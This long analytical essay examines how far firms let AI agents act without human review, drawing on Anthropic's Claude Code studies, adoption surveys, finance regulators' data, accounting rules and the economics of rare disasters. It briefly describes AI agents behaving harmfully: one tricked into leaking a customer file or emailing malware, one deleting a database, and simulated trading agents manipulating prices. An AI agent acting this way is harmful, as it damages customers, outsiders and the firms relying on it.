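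The 0.8% figure is a share of actions, not decisions. A refund agent might take 49 steps to look up the order, read the complaint and check the policy, and then send the money. Only 2% of its actions would be irreversible, but every case would end with one. In Anthropic's sample, 0.8% is still about 8,000 actions.

Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Sampling by action also gives extra weight to agents that work in many small steps, such as programming agents that edit a file repeatedly. Programmers can usually restore an earlier version of a file, which probably helps explain why so few actions looked irreversible. Irreversible actions could be much more common among agents that make payments or write to customers.

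People seemed to be less involved in harder work. Claude classified 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, as having human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users who grant more independence. The first explanation fits the cost rule, since more steps take more work to review. But an error in a complex task may also do more harm, so the rule doesn't necessarily favor less review.

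Anthropic also grouped similar actions and averaged Claude's scores for risk and autonomy, both on a scale from 1 to 10. These are some of the groups near the extremes:

| Kind of action | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Putting bug fixes into live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
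| Checking that a computer system is running | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Few groups scored high on both risk and autonomy. This is consistent with firms supervising the more dangerous work more closely, but the scores are rough. A risk score of 2.2 seems low for a program that trades money unsupervised, and Anthropic can't tell whether the trades were real or part of a test. It suspects that many of the riskiest actions in the sample were security tests.

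To protect privacy, Anthropic leaves out any group of actions that too few customers perform. The chart of risk and autonomy could therefore miss an unusual deployment in which an agent has a lot of autonomy over something dangerous. Such deployments may matter more to the risk of rare, severe failures than routine uses such as meeting reminders.

### How users change with experience

Anthropic can follow whole Claude Code sessions and measure how far users shift from approving each action to stepping in when needed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

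Anthropic describes the first change as a steady accumulation of trust, but some of it may instead reflect who keeps using the product. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent had probably stopped using it long before they reached 750 sessions. Following the same users over time would better distinguish the two explanations.

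The rise in interruptions may matter less than it seems. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that experienced users don't intervene much more often than new ones. At about four turns per session, which Anthropic later found to be typical, new users interrupt about once every five sessions and experienced users about once every three. Many interruptions also have little to do with catching a dangerous mistake. In 32% of them, people supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

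Claude Code stops to ask questions more often than people interrupt it. It asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stops to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 11% of stops are to get approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, so a firm that buys the agent also gets some of the developer's judgment about when to consult a person. Asking helps with severe failures only if the agent detects its own uncertainty.

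### Whether agents could handle more

The median Claude Code turn lasts around 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the threshold for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, then fell somewhat as many new users arrived.

The rise was smooth across Anthropic's releases of new models. Anthropic infers that existing models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them, and calls this gap a "deployment overhang." It also cites an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person nearly five hours.

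The comparison with METR's estimate is weak evidence for an overhang. As Anthropic acknowledges, METR measured how long the work would take a person, not how long the model ran, and its tests had no real-world consequences. The estimate also assumes a 50% success rate, which is far too low for many jobs. A firm could reasonably let an agent try a task it completes half the time if failures do little harm and are easy to spot. But if the same agent were paying refunds, a firm that held back would be following the cost rule.

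Anthropic also earns money when people use its agents more, and The Decoder notes that OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, have promoted similar arguments. These arguments may well be right about ordinary work, but average success rates and typical session lengths can't show whether users are too cautious about rare disasters.

### Who decides what in a coding session

A follow-up study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examined the decisions made in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions included what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished. Execution decisions included which files to change, what code to write and which commands to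 run.

On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Claude took about 10 actions per instruction, and sometimes more than 100. It took about eight when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

Claude Code users who knew more about the subject delegated more work at a time. Claude rated users' expertise from their transcripts, and a typical instruction from a novice set off about five actions, compared with 12 for an expert. In Logg and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, national security professionals largely ignored advice from algorithms. But they were weighing an algorithm's forecast against their own, while expert users of Claude Code were telling an agent what to produce and could often test the result.

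Experts also got better results. Anthropic counts a session as a verified success only if there is hard evidence, such as passing tests. Sessions rated as novice met that standard 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for sessions rated intermediate or higher. Anthropic compared similar tasks to reduce the chance that experts had chosen easier work. But the same model judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, so a session that goes well may make the user look more expert.

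The planning figure suggests that programmers still set the direction in most sessions. But Anthropic left out non-interactive use, where a program starts the agent and nobody exchanges messages with it, and says this is a substantial share of activity. The agents with the most autonomy are likely to be among those left out. The 70% therefore describes how people divide decisions when they are present and doesn't measure how often they are present.

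### Why surveys disagree about how many firms use AI

Even the number of firms that use AI varies widely between surveys:

| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau supplement, November 2025 to January 2026 | Nationally representative sample of US firms | 18% used AI in at least one business function |
| UK government survey, January to April 2026 | 3,503 UK businesses, by telephone | 32% used AI |
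| Survey of US corporate executives | Nearly 750 executives | More than half of firms had invested in AI |
| Four-country survey | Nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | 69% of firms actively used AI |

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), the source of the Census figures, also weights firms by their number of employees, which raises the share using AI from 18% to 32%. For example, if one company with 910 employees uses AI and nine with 10 employees each don't, 10% of the companies use AI but 91% of the employees work for one that does. The Census figures imply that firms using AI had about twice as many employees, on average, as the rest. A survey that reaches mainly larger firms will therefore find much more AI use, even if everyone answers accurately.

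Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. In the Census survey, 18% of firms reported using AI in business functions, while 23% reported that workers used it for their tasks. Bonney and colleagues found that workers could be using AI at a firm that hadn't adopted it, and that a firm could have adopted AI without its workers using it. A firm may therefore have handed some decisions to AI without anyone in charge choosing to.

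The share of UK businesses using AI doubled in a year, from 16% to 32%, according to Ingham's *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (2026). The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) describes a representative sample of businesses. The two figures could both be accurate, since the surveys were taken a year apart.

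Executives may also overestimate how much AI is being used, or how much it helps. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, the survey of nearly 750 executives, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found that perceived productivity gains were larger than measured ones. The researchers think revenue may be slow to reflect real improvements. That could be right, but executives who have just spent money on AI also have a reason to believe it is working.

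### Using AI and delegating to it

Most of these figures are poor measures of autonomy, because they count an employee who asks a chatbot to polish a letter as AI use, just as they count an agent that approves loans by itself. The Census supplement is somewhat more informative. Of the firms using AI, 66% used it to augment tasks, and only 2% reported reducing employment. The workers' most common uses were writing, analyzing documents and looking for information, which are mostly ways of preparing a decision.

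*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), the four-country survey, also suggests that much of the use was shallow. Nine in ten executives reported that AI had no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. If firms had handed a large share of their decisions to agents, more executives would presumably have noticed an effect. They expected larger effects over the next three years, including a 1.4% rise in productivity and a 0.7% cut in jobs.

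The executives themselves used AI for only 1.5 hours a week on average, while Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Programmers who turn on automatic approval have seen the agent make many mistakes, but an executive who decides how much authority to give a customer service agent may have to rely on what vendors and staff report.

In *AI Adoption Research*, the first wave of the UK government survey, 84% of businesses using AI reported at least some human input or checking. That answer applies to all kinds of AI and covers anything from reading every output to glancing at a few each month. The share of businesses that review every decision is therefore at most 84%, and probably far lower.

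### What financial firms let agents do

The clearest survey figures on agents' authority come from British finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the fourth survey of the subject by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full survey, including the detailed questions about agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year.

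The firms reported several kinds of agent, so these shares overlap:

| What the agent may do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support people's decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited human involvement | 2% |

So only about two firms had broadly autonomous agents. Even if the 105 had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly have been from 0.5% to 7%. The sample wasn't random, and firms interested in agents may have been more willing to finish the survey. If none of the other 91 respondents had any agents, the share with agents would fall from 80% to 43%.

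The respondents were also answering the authorities that supervise them, and a bank has good reason to describe its controls as reassuringly as it truthfully can. DIGIT reports that 94% of the firms had company-wide AI policies or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and only around half reported periodic system reviews.

Another survey seems to contradict the 2% figure. In June 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. This implies that about 58% of financial firms had agents with autonomy.

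Much of the conflict may come from what counts as autonomy. A refund agent with a $100 limit would count as autonomous in a broad sense but wouldn't belong among the 2%. In the UK survey, 46% of firms had agents that acted within predefined rules, so at least that many had agents that did more than support decisions. If none of these firms were also counted in the next two rows of the table, the total would be 70%. The Alliance's 58% falls between these two figures, though the surveys covered different firms, so the match could be partly luck.

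"Deployed" can also mean different things. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services*, a law firm's summary of a global survey, reports that over half of financial firms were experimenting with agents but only about 21% had moved beyond a pilot. In the UK survey, the most common agents were for coding and office productivity, so a bank could count as having deployed agents because its programmers use one. Burges Salmon thinks the 21% are mostly young technology companies using products with built-in regulatory rules and risk limits.

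*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, describes the industry as accelerating toward increasingly autonomous agents. The UK figures show that firms are adopting agents quickly but very rarely give them broad autonomy. Even counting plans for the following year, at most 9% expected to use agents for their most sensitive decisions, such as trading, making payments or approving outcomes for customers.

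Some of the largest financial firms seem to take the same position. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese report drawing on the *Financial Times*, says that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades. It also describes a simulation from the Wharton business school in which trading programs that didn't communicate reacted to one another's moves until they were in effect manipulating prices. A bank would not discover this behavior by testing its own agent in isolation.

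Firms that keep decisions with people may still depend on software they don't understand well. According to the same report, only 24% of the UK respondents said they had a deep understanding of their outside suppliers' AI systems, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances about safety. An executive at such a firm may know that an agent can't approve loans, but not how it chooses the facts that the loan officer sees.

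### How One New Zealand sorts its decisions

Surveys that count agents don't show how a firm decides where to use them. *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research, draws on 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine large companies in telecommunications, finance, manufacturing and law. The center sorts decisions by ambiguity and risk. A decision has low ambiguity when the data clearly determine the answer, and high risk when a wrong choice has serious consequences, which are often harder to reverse.

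Its main example is One New Zealand, a telecommunications company that had more than 50 agents in early 2026:

| Type of decision | Ambiguity | Risk | Example | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | Choosing which customers a campaign should reach | Builds the list, which marketing staff review |
| Consequential | Low | High | Upgrading a customer's plan | Acts within limits, with people handling exceptions |
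| Exploratory | High | Low | Thinking of ideas for a campaign | Drafts options, which marketing staff choose from |
| Strategic | High | High | Managing power use across the network | Analyzes data and recommends, while people decide |

MIT CISR recommends automating routine decisions, but in these examples the agent has more freedom in the consequential decision. Agents resolve more than 60% of the questions that customers ask in the company's app, while staff still check every customer list before a campaign starts. The amount of review needed probably explains this. A campaign needs one check, but the company concluded that having a person answer every customer's question would slow the service down without necessarily improving it.

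The matrix leaves out that cost and how often the decision comes up. Checking a customer list and checking a $20 refund could look much the same if judged only by ambiguity and risk, but a firm that does one 10 times a month and the other 10,000 times has good reason to treat them differently.

One New Zealand also has some rules that it won't break to save money. For example, it must never get a customer's price wrong, and it uses this rule to decide which customer decisions to automate and which need a person. A strict rule is easy to explain to staff, but both agents and employees can make mistakes, so the company still has to choose how much to spend on making wrong prices unlikely.

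The company introduces agents to small groups of customers first, which should reveal common mistakes but probably not rare ones. Every agent has a named business owner who answers for its results, as Wiles recommends. The chief financial officer owned an agent that reconciles financial accounts, but a finance leader in the AI team looked after it day to day, so the chief financial officer may hear about its mistakes secondhand.

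Decisions can also move from one category to another. One New Zealand's marketing staff first asked agents for ideas and drafts, and are now developing campaigns that agents run from start to finish. MIT CISR regards this as a move from exploratory to strategic decisions. The company has also been adding automation that acts on its own analysis in network management, even though network management is the example of a decision led by people. The categories describe agents' authority at one moment and don't seem to keep it from growing.

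One New Zealand approved the material that MIT CISR used, and companies that belong to the center fund its research. The account is therefore good evidence of how executives explain their choices but poor evidence of how well those choices work. MIT CISR also says in *Decision Rights, Autonomy, and Value in the Agentic AI Enterprise*, a description of its current project, that the field as a whole has little empirical evidence on how to divide decision rights between agents and people.

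### Which decisions go first

People delegate the most to agents in programming, particularly decisions about how to carry out a task that a person has set. Programming has several advantages for delegation: tests can quickly show whether code works, errors usually do no harm until someone releases the code, and programmers were among the first to build agents. According to Anthropic's February study, checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance can take much more effort, which could slow the growth of trust there.

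The order in which firms start using AI differs from the order in which they give it authority. Bonney and colleagues found that 45% of firms using AI used it in strategy, slightly more than the 41% that used it in information technology. Presumably few of those firms let AI set their strategy. Asking AI for advice on a difficult, ambiguous decision carries little risk, because an executive can ignore a bad answer.

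Finance firms seem slow to let agents release payments because a mistake could be expensive and hard to reverse. Ambiguity doesn't explain the delay, since whether to release a payment is often a well-defined question with a clear answer in the records. Firms are further along in using agents to answer customers. In the UK survey, 16% of firms used agents for automated communications and 34% expected to within a year.

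Refunds are an exception. Amazon sells an agent that issues them, and Wu and colleagues' platform let an agent negotiate them with customers, whereas financial firms reserve approving an outcome for a customer for people. The most a firm can lose from a bad decision matters as well as the type of decision, and a retailer can cap the loss on each refund. Financial firms may also be more cautious because of the rules they work under.

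Programming is moving toward work with more outside consequences. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software rose from 14% to 21%. Operating software includes deploying it and monitoring live systems, where a mistake can reach customers immediately. Some of these sessions may have involved harmless test systems, so the shift doesn't necessarily mean users were taking greater risks with each task.

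AI companies might delegate earliest, because they have the newest models and staff who know them well. Anthropic's February study found that Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of the company's own employees doubled between August and December 2025, while their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Employees may have intervened less because the agent made fewer mistakes, or because they had stopped looking as closely. The doubled success rate favors the first explanation, though Claude judged whether the tasks succeeded.

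These figures are a year old, and they don't separate research decisions from ordinary programming. The division between planning and execution suggests which research decisions organizations would hand over first. An agent can write the code for an experiment, run it and fix whatever breaks, and a researcher can check much of that work with little effort. It is harder to check an agent's choice of which experiment to run, or its judgment of whether a surprising result is real. Agents have more autonomy where a score determines how good the result is. In Anthropic's logs, agents that entered machine learning models in data science competitions were among the most independent.

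Most decisions about the direction of research have no such score, so researchers have a stronger reason to keep them, but they could still lose some real authority over these decisions. Suppose an agent reads hundreds of past results and proposes three experiments, and a researcher picks the second. A log might record the planning decision as the researcher's, although the agent had already ruled out every other option.

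## How firms' costing treats rare severe failures

Under the simple cost rule, letting the refund agent decide alone was cheapest, but the invented figures behind that result cover only ordinary mistakes. Suppose the agent, acting alone, also makes a disastrous error once per million decisions, such as sending the retailer's entire customer file to a fraudster who asked for a copy of a receipt, and that each such error costs $5 million. Suppose too that reviewers stop 90% of these errors and that employees working alone never make them.

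| Arrangement | Cost without severe failures | Expected cost of severe failures | Total per refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | $4.30 | none | $4.30 |
| Agent with review | $2.20 | $0.50 | $2.70 |
| Agent alone | $1.00 | $5.00 | $6.00 |

The agent alone is now the most expensive option, and the reviewed agent is the cheapest. That ranking depends on how well reviewers spot disasters. If they stopped only half of them, as they do with ordinary errors, the reviewed agent would cost $4.70 and an employee working alone would be cheapest. The assumption about employees matters less, because the reviewed agent would still cost the least even if employees made the disastrous error a third as often as the agent.

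A retailer might still choose the agent alone because its accounts leave out the $5.00, its managers underestimate it or expect to leave before it comes due, or someone else has to pay it.

### What the accounts leave out

At 100,000 refund decisions a year, the retailer has about a 90% chance of having no severe failure in a given year. In such a year, the agent alone costs $100,000, compared with $220,000 for the agent with review and $430,000 for employees. Canceling review therefore appears to save $120,000 a year, but it also adds $450,000 a year in expected losses that the accounts don't show.

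ASC 450 is the US accounting rule on possible losses. Deloitte's guide to the rule, *Loss Contingencies and Commitments*, explains that a company charges a possible loss against profit only if it is probable that the company had already incurred the loss by the date of the accounts and the company can reasonably estimate the amount. The rule gives no percentages, but Deloitte puts "probable" at 70% or more and notes that in practice "remote" means 10% or less. A company describes losses between those levels in the notes to its accounts without charging them against profit, and it generally doesn't have to mention remote ones.

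Companies in many other countries follow the International Accounting Standards Board's *International Accounting Standard 37 Provisions, Contingent Liabilities and Contingent Assets* (IAS 37). Its threshold is lower, since "probable" in IAS 37 means more likely than not. But it also requires a reliable estimate and an obligation that arises from a past event.

A 10% chance of failure in a year falls short of both thresholds. Even a much higher chance would not qualify, because the loss must arise from a past event. Deloitte quotes the US standard's example of a company with a fleet of vehicles, which should not record losses for injuries its vehicles may cause in future, even if it can estimate them well. Similarly, a retailer that felt sure its agent would fail next year, and knew what the failure would cost, could not charge the loss to this year's profit.

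Until 1975, American companies without insurance could charge themselves a regular amount for the risk they carried, according to Jorgensen and Mano (1982) in *FASB Statement No. 5*. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which sets US accounting rules, then banned the practice. It also said that companies generally need not disclose that they are uninsured, which Jorgensen and Mano thought went too far.

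Because of the ban, insured and uninsured companies report very different costs for the same risk. If an insurer charged the retailer exactly the expected loss, the premium would be $500,000 a year, and the retailer would report a cost of $600,000 for the agent alone. A retailer that carries the risk itself reports a cost of $100,000 in most years.

These rules make sense because a charge against profit only moves a cost from one year to another and provides no money to pay for an accident. If companies could book vague future risks, they might also understate their profits in good years and overstate them in bad ones. IAS 37 states that uncertainty does not justify excessive provisions.

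Accountants use expected losses elsewhere. In an example in IAS 37, a company expects 20% of the goods it has sold to have minor defects and 5% major ones. Repairs would cost 1 million if every product had a minor defect and 4 million if every product had a major one, so the company books 400,000 (20% of 1 million plus 5% of 4 million). US companies similarly book expected losses on money customers owe them, even when nonpayment isn't probable. In both cases the sale has already happened, whereas next year's refund decisions haven't been made yet.

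A severe failure can stay out of the accounts for a while after it happens. Suppose the agent has sent out the customer file and no customer knows yet. Under the 1975 wording of the US rule, reproduced in PCAOB's *AU Section 337B* (1975), the retailer has to disclose a claim nobody has made yet only if it thinks someone will probably make it and there is a reasonable possibility of losing.

Herrmann (2011), in *Inside Straight*, a column for company lawyers, describes a 2010 FASB draft that would have made companies disclose even remote claims against them if the impact could be severe. FASB received more than 300 comment letters, and companies objected that the disclosures would expose privileged legal advice. It suspended the project that November. The draft covered only claims that somebody had already made, so it would not have applied to an agent that had yet to fail. Internationally,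 the IASB is revising IAS 37, but the topics it discussed in November 2026, such as government levies and how companies should switch to the new rules, have little bearing on future accidents.

A retailer can still cost its agent correctly, because these rules govern published accounts and a manager can add $5.00 per refund to an internal spreadsheet. Leaving that amount out of the published accounts affects her decision only if she relies on reported profit, perhaps because her bonus depends on it. Accounting standards contain no evidence of how often managers rely on reported profit this way.

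### What managers learn from a clean record

To add the right charge, the manager needs to know how often the agent fails severely. Suppose it has worked for three years, making 300,000 decisions, without a severe failure. If it failed severely once in 100,000 decisions on average, the chance of seeing no such failures in that time would be about 5%. The manager can therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 1 in 100,000. That limit is ten times the true rate, and an agent failing that often would cost $51 per refund when working alone.

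Dropping review makes sense only if the agent makes fewer than about one severe failure per 3.75 million decisions. At that rate, the $1.20 saved on each refund equals the extra expected loss. The retailer would need more than 11 million decisions without a severe failure to show from its own record, with the same confidence, that the agent's failure rate is below this threshold. That would take over 110 years.

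Three years without a severe failure reveal very little about the risk of one, but experiments suggest that many people find such a record more reassuring than they should. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) distinguish decisions from description, where people read the odds, from decisions from experience, where they know only what has happened to them. People tend to give a rare bad outcome too much weight when they read its probability, but too little when they learn the odds by trying an option repeatedly.

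In one kind of experiment, people choose repeatedly between a sure loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, which have the same average loss. At first, when they have only a description of the options, they tend to take the sure loss. After seeing the results of fewer than five rounds, they come to prefer the gamble. Barron and Erev (2003) found a similar preference even when the gamble was slightly worse on average. People who learned from experience chose a 10% chance of losing 32 over a sure loss of 3 about 60% of the time.

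Small samples explain some of this. Someone who tries an option 10 times has a 60% chance of never seeing an outcome that comes up 5% of the time. Fox and Hadar (2006) suggested that such samples account for the difference between choices made from description and choices made from experience. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people underweight rare events by more than small samples would explain. The dispute makes little difference to the retailer, because a manager whose firm has never had a severe failure has no experience of one to weigh.

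The pattern seems fairly secure. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, describe the discrepancies between description-based and experience-based choices as systematic. Their data, released as *Multi-publication data set on experienced-based and description-based risky choice* (2018), come from 28 publications.

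It is less clear how far these results apply to firms. "Rare" in these experiments means once in 10 or 20 tries, which is far more often than once in a million. The participants also decide alone, while a retailer can ask its lawyers, its software supplier or a statistician.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reviews research on how people and firms handle unlikely disasters. Most of it concerns individuals who buy too little insurance, but Trout cites work on managers that finds the same biases. Older firms in industries that have already seen disasters tend to do better. If that is right, firms using AI agents are at a disadvantage, since the technology is so new. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an obvious interest in the case for insurance, although it didn't fund the article.)

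Pooling records would make the rate of severe failures much easier to estimate. If 1,000 retailers used equally reliable agents without review, they would have about 100 severe failures a year in total, and anyone who could see all their records could soon estimate the rate well. But about 900 of the retailers would have no severe failures that year, and the others would have reason not to disclose theirs.

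### Managers who will have moved on

Trout also quotes a common explanation from research on industrial disasters: managers stay in a post for only a few years and have to satisfy investors every quarter, so it is hard to hold them accountable for preventing very rare accidents.

This argument is persuasive for some precautions but less so for others, such as review, which costs money every year and reduces the risk in that same year. A manager who cancels review and stays for three years gets three years of savings and three years of extra risk, so a short stay doesn't by itself give her a reason to cancel.

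A manager's short tenure matters more when the firm has to pay for prevention up front. Suppose the retailer could spend $2 million rebuilding its systems to prevent 90% of the agent's severe failures without any review. This would save an expected $450,000 a year and pay for itself in about four and a half years. A manager who expects to leave after three years would bear the whole cost in her budget but see only $1.35 million of expected benefit, and she would see an actual saving only if a severe failure would otherwise have happened in that time.

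Harm can take years to surface, which may make it hard to establish who canceled the review. A fraudster may use stolen customer details long after the theft, and lawsuits take longer still.

A manager also has much less to lose than the firm. Suppose she receives 10% of the savings she reports, which comes to $36,000 over three years if she cancels review. Canceling it raises the chance of at least one severe failure in that time from about 3% to 26%. If such a failure would cost her $100,000 in lost earnings, the extra risk costs her about $23,000 on average. On average, then, she gains about $13,000 while the firm loses $990,000. This is true even if she knows the failure rate exactly and plans to stay for all three years.

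Trout notes that, according to a large body of sociological research, managers resist safety spending when it conflicts with profit. As Trout acknowledges, this doesn't show that they are wrong to resist, since some safety spending costs more than it saves. To show that managers underprice risk, a researcher would have to compare what they refuse to spend with the losses the spending would prevent.

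### Losses that somebody else pays

Economists call a firm judgment-proof if it can't pay for all the harm it might cause. Suppose a small retailer can lose at most $1 million, because it would then be bankrupt. For this firm, a $5 million disaster is a $1 million disaster:

| Arrangement | Cost per refund if the firm pays for everything | Cost per refund if it can lose at most $1 million |
|---|---|---|
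| Human alone | $4.30 | $4.30 |
| Agent with review | $2.70 | $2.30 |
| Agent alone | $6.00 | $2.00 |

The small retailer prefers to use the agent without review. The other $4 million of each disaster falls on its customers, their banks and anyone else with a claim. They bear expected losses of $400,000 a year so that the retailer can save $30,000. With these figures, a firm would choose review only if it stood to lose more than about $1.33 million in each disaster.

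Better accounting or statistics wouldn't change this decision, because the small retailer isn't mistaken about its own interests. It also has no reason to insure the other $4 million voluntarily, since, as Trout points out, buying insurance against liabilities it would never have to pay is against its interest.

A rich firm can be in the same position if its victims can't make it pay. They may never find out which company leaked their details, or each may have lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer. If victims recover only a fifth of the harm on average, the rich firm also expects to lose $1 million from a $5 million disaster, so it makes the same choice as the small retailer.

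Trout distinguishes harm to customers from harm to outsiders. Customers can take their business elsewhere, so a retailer has some reason to protect them even where the law is weak. Outsiders have no such influence, so the retailer may not lose a single sale if a hacker tricks its agent into emailing malware to thousands of strangers.

In economic models that Trout cites, sellers take less care when buyers can tell less about a product's safety. Shoppers can easily compare how quickly two retailers pay refunds but can hardly compare the odds of a disaster that neither has had. Pressure from customers may therefore make agents better at ordinary refunds while doing little about the worst failures.

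Very large firms may also expect government help. Trout notes that governments can't credibly promise to let a critical industry collapse or to leave disaster victims without relief. This is hardly relevant to a retailer, but it could matter to a large bank whose agents make payments.

Trout describes an argument by Beard that a firm close to bankruptcy may spend more on care, because it would lose that money to its creditors anyway if a disaster happened. The effect grows with the likelihood of bankruptcy, so it is weak for rare failures.

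Bankruptcy would also cost owners the firm's future profits, and in a model by Evans and Gilpatric that Trout discusses, owners take that loss into account. If the small retailer's future profits are worth $2 million on top of the money in its accounts, its owners stand to lose $3 million. The agent alone then costs them $4.00 per refund, compared with $2.50 with review, so they keep the review.

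Evans and Gilpatric found the opposite when poor profits are the main threat to the firm. A startup that may run out of cash by summer has little reason to spend $120,000 on precautions against an unlikely disaster, because saving that money could decide whether it survives. In the model, such firms take even less care than their limited assets would suggest. Young firms with little money and an urgent need to cut costs therefore seem the most likely to give an agent too much autonomy.

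### Why firms might be too cautious

There are also serious reasons to think that firms overestimate the expected cost of severe failures. Before a retailer has used an agent, its managers know about disasters only from descriptions, and people tend to give small probabilities too much weight when they learn about them this way. Trout adds that people judge an event more likely when examples come to mind easily. A news story about an agent that deleted a company's database is easy to remember, while the millions of refunds that went through without trouble don't make the news.

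A fairly small overestimate of risk would change the retailer's choice. If managers think the agent's severe failures are more than about four times as common as they are, an employee working alone looks cheaper than an agent with review. By choosing the employee, the retailer pays $1.60 more per refund than it needs to, or $160,000 a year.

People are less predictable when the probability is extremely small. Trout reports that they seem either to round it down to zero or to exaggerate it greatly, and that they are more likely to pay attention to it when they are worried. Two managers could therefore read the same warning about a one-in-a-million failure and make opposite mistakes.

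Blame can also make managers too cautious. Suppose a severe failure would cost the firm only $500,000. The agent would then cost $1.50 per refund without review and $2.25 with it, so the firm should cancel review. But if a failure would cost the manager $200,000 in lost earnings, the extra risk from canceling review costs her about $46,000 over three years, which is more than the $36,000 bonus. She therefore keeps the review, and the firm wastes $75,000 a year.

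Public agencies and hospitals may be similarly cautious, because their managers seldom share in savings but can expect an inquiry after a disaster. Managers who have large bonuses and a good chance of finding another job have less to fear from a disaster.

Accounting rules can make firms more cautious. The accounts show nothing for an accident until it happens, and then the whole loss comes out of that year's profit. The rules don't let a firm spread a $5 million loss over the ten years it took to occur, which would make it a tolerable expense. Executives who want steady profits may pay more than the expected loss to avoid taking such a hit in a single year.

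Reputational damage can make a firm's own loss larger than the total harm. If customers leave the retailer after a leak and buy from its competitors, the competitors gain much of the profit the retailer loses. Most of that loss is a transfer between firms, but the retailer will still count all of it. With the figures used here, the retailer would keep refund decisions with employees if a severe failure would cost it more than $21 million in total, even though the reviewed agent is cheaper when only the $5 million of real harm is counted.

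A firm may also take more care than is efficient when liability is the main threat to its survival, as Evans and Gilpatric found. If a $5 million claim would bankrupt a retailer whose owners value its future at $25 million, the owners have a strong reason not to use the agent at all. Some of that $25 million would be a real loss to staff and suppliers, but competitors would probably take over much of the retailer's business.

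Economic models give conflicting results about how reliable these market pressures are. In some that Trout cites, a firm's reputation can make up for what customers don't know about safety, though less so as competition increases. In others, firms selling very similar products compete so hard on safety that they take too much care.

Description and experience may also affect a firm in sequence. A retailer that has only read about agents may insist on approving every refund long after this has stopped being worthwhile. Once it has used one for a year without a disaster, its managers may become too relaxed. Claude Code users' shift toward automatic approval would fit this pattern, but they also learn about ordinary errors as they go, so their behavior doesn't show that they underestimate the risk of rare ones.

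If this is right, low adoption is poor evidence that firms will remain cautious. Managers who refuse to try an agent because of a frightening story may later adopt it, then stop reviewing its work because nothing has gone wrong. A severe failure at a well-known company could make them cautious again until they forget it.

This kind of caution also protects some people better than others. A famous retailer can lose its reputation and its customers, so it may well do enough to protect those customers from harm, or even too much. It has much less reason to worry about strangers who can't trace the harm back to it. A small firm with few assets and little reputation has less reason to worry about either group.

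## Evidence from pollution, oil drilling and workplace safety

Decades of research on older hazards provide some evidence on why firms might give too little weight to severe failures. They may misjudge the risk, their managers may focus on the short term, or somebody else may bear the losses. Most of the studies cover fairly regular harm, such as chemical waste and workplace injuries, so they are an imperfect guide to rare disasters. Oil well blowouts are probably the closest match.

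### DuPont's decision to keep polluting

From 1951 to 2013, the chemical company DuPont released a toxic substance called PFOA, or C8, from a plant in West Virginia that used it to make Teflon. In 1984, employees quietly collected tap water from the area, and the company found C8 in it. Executives met that May to consider three options: stop using C8, keep using it but incinerate the waste, or change nothing. They chose to change nothing, and DuPont later more than doubled its production of C8.

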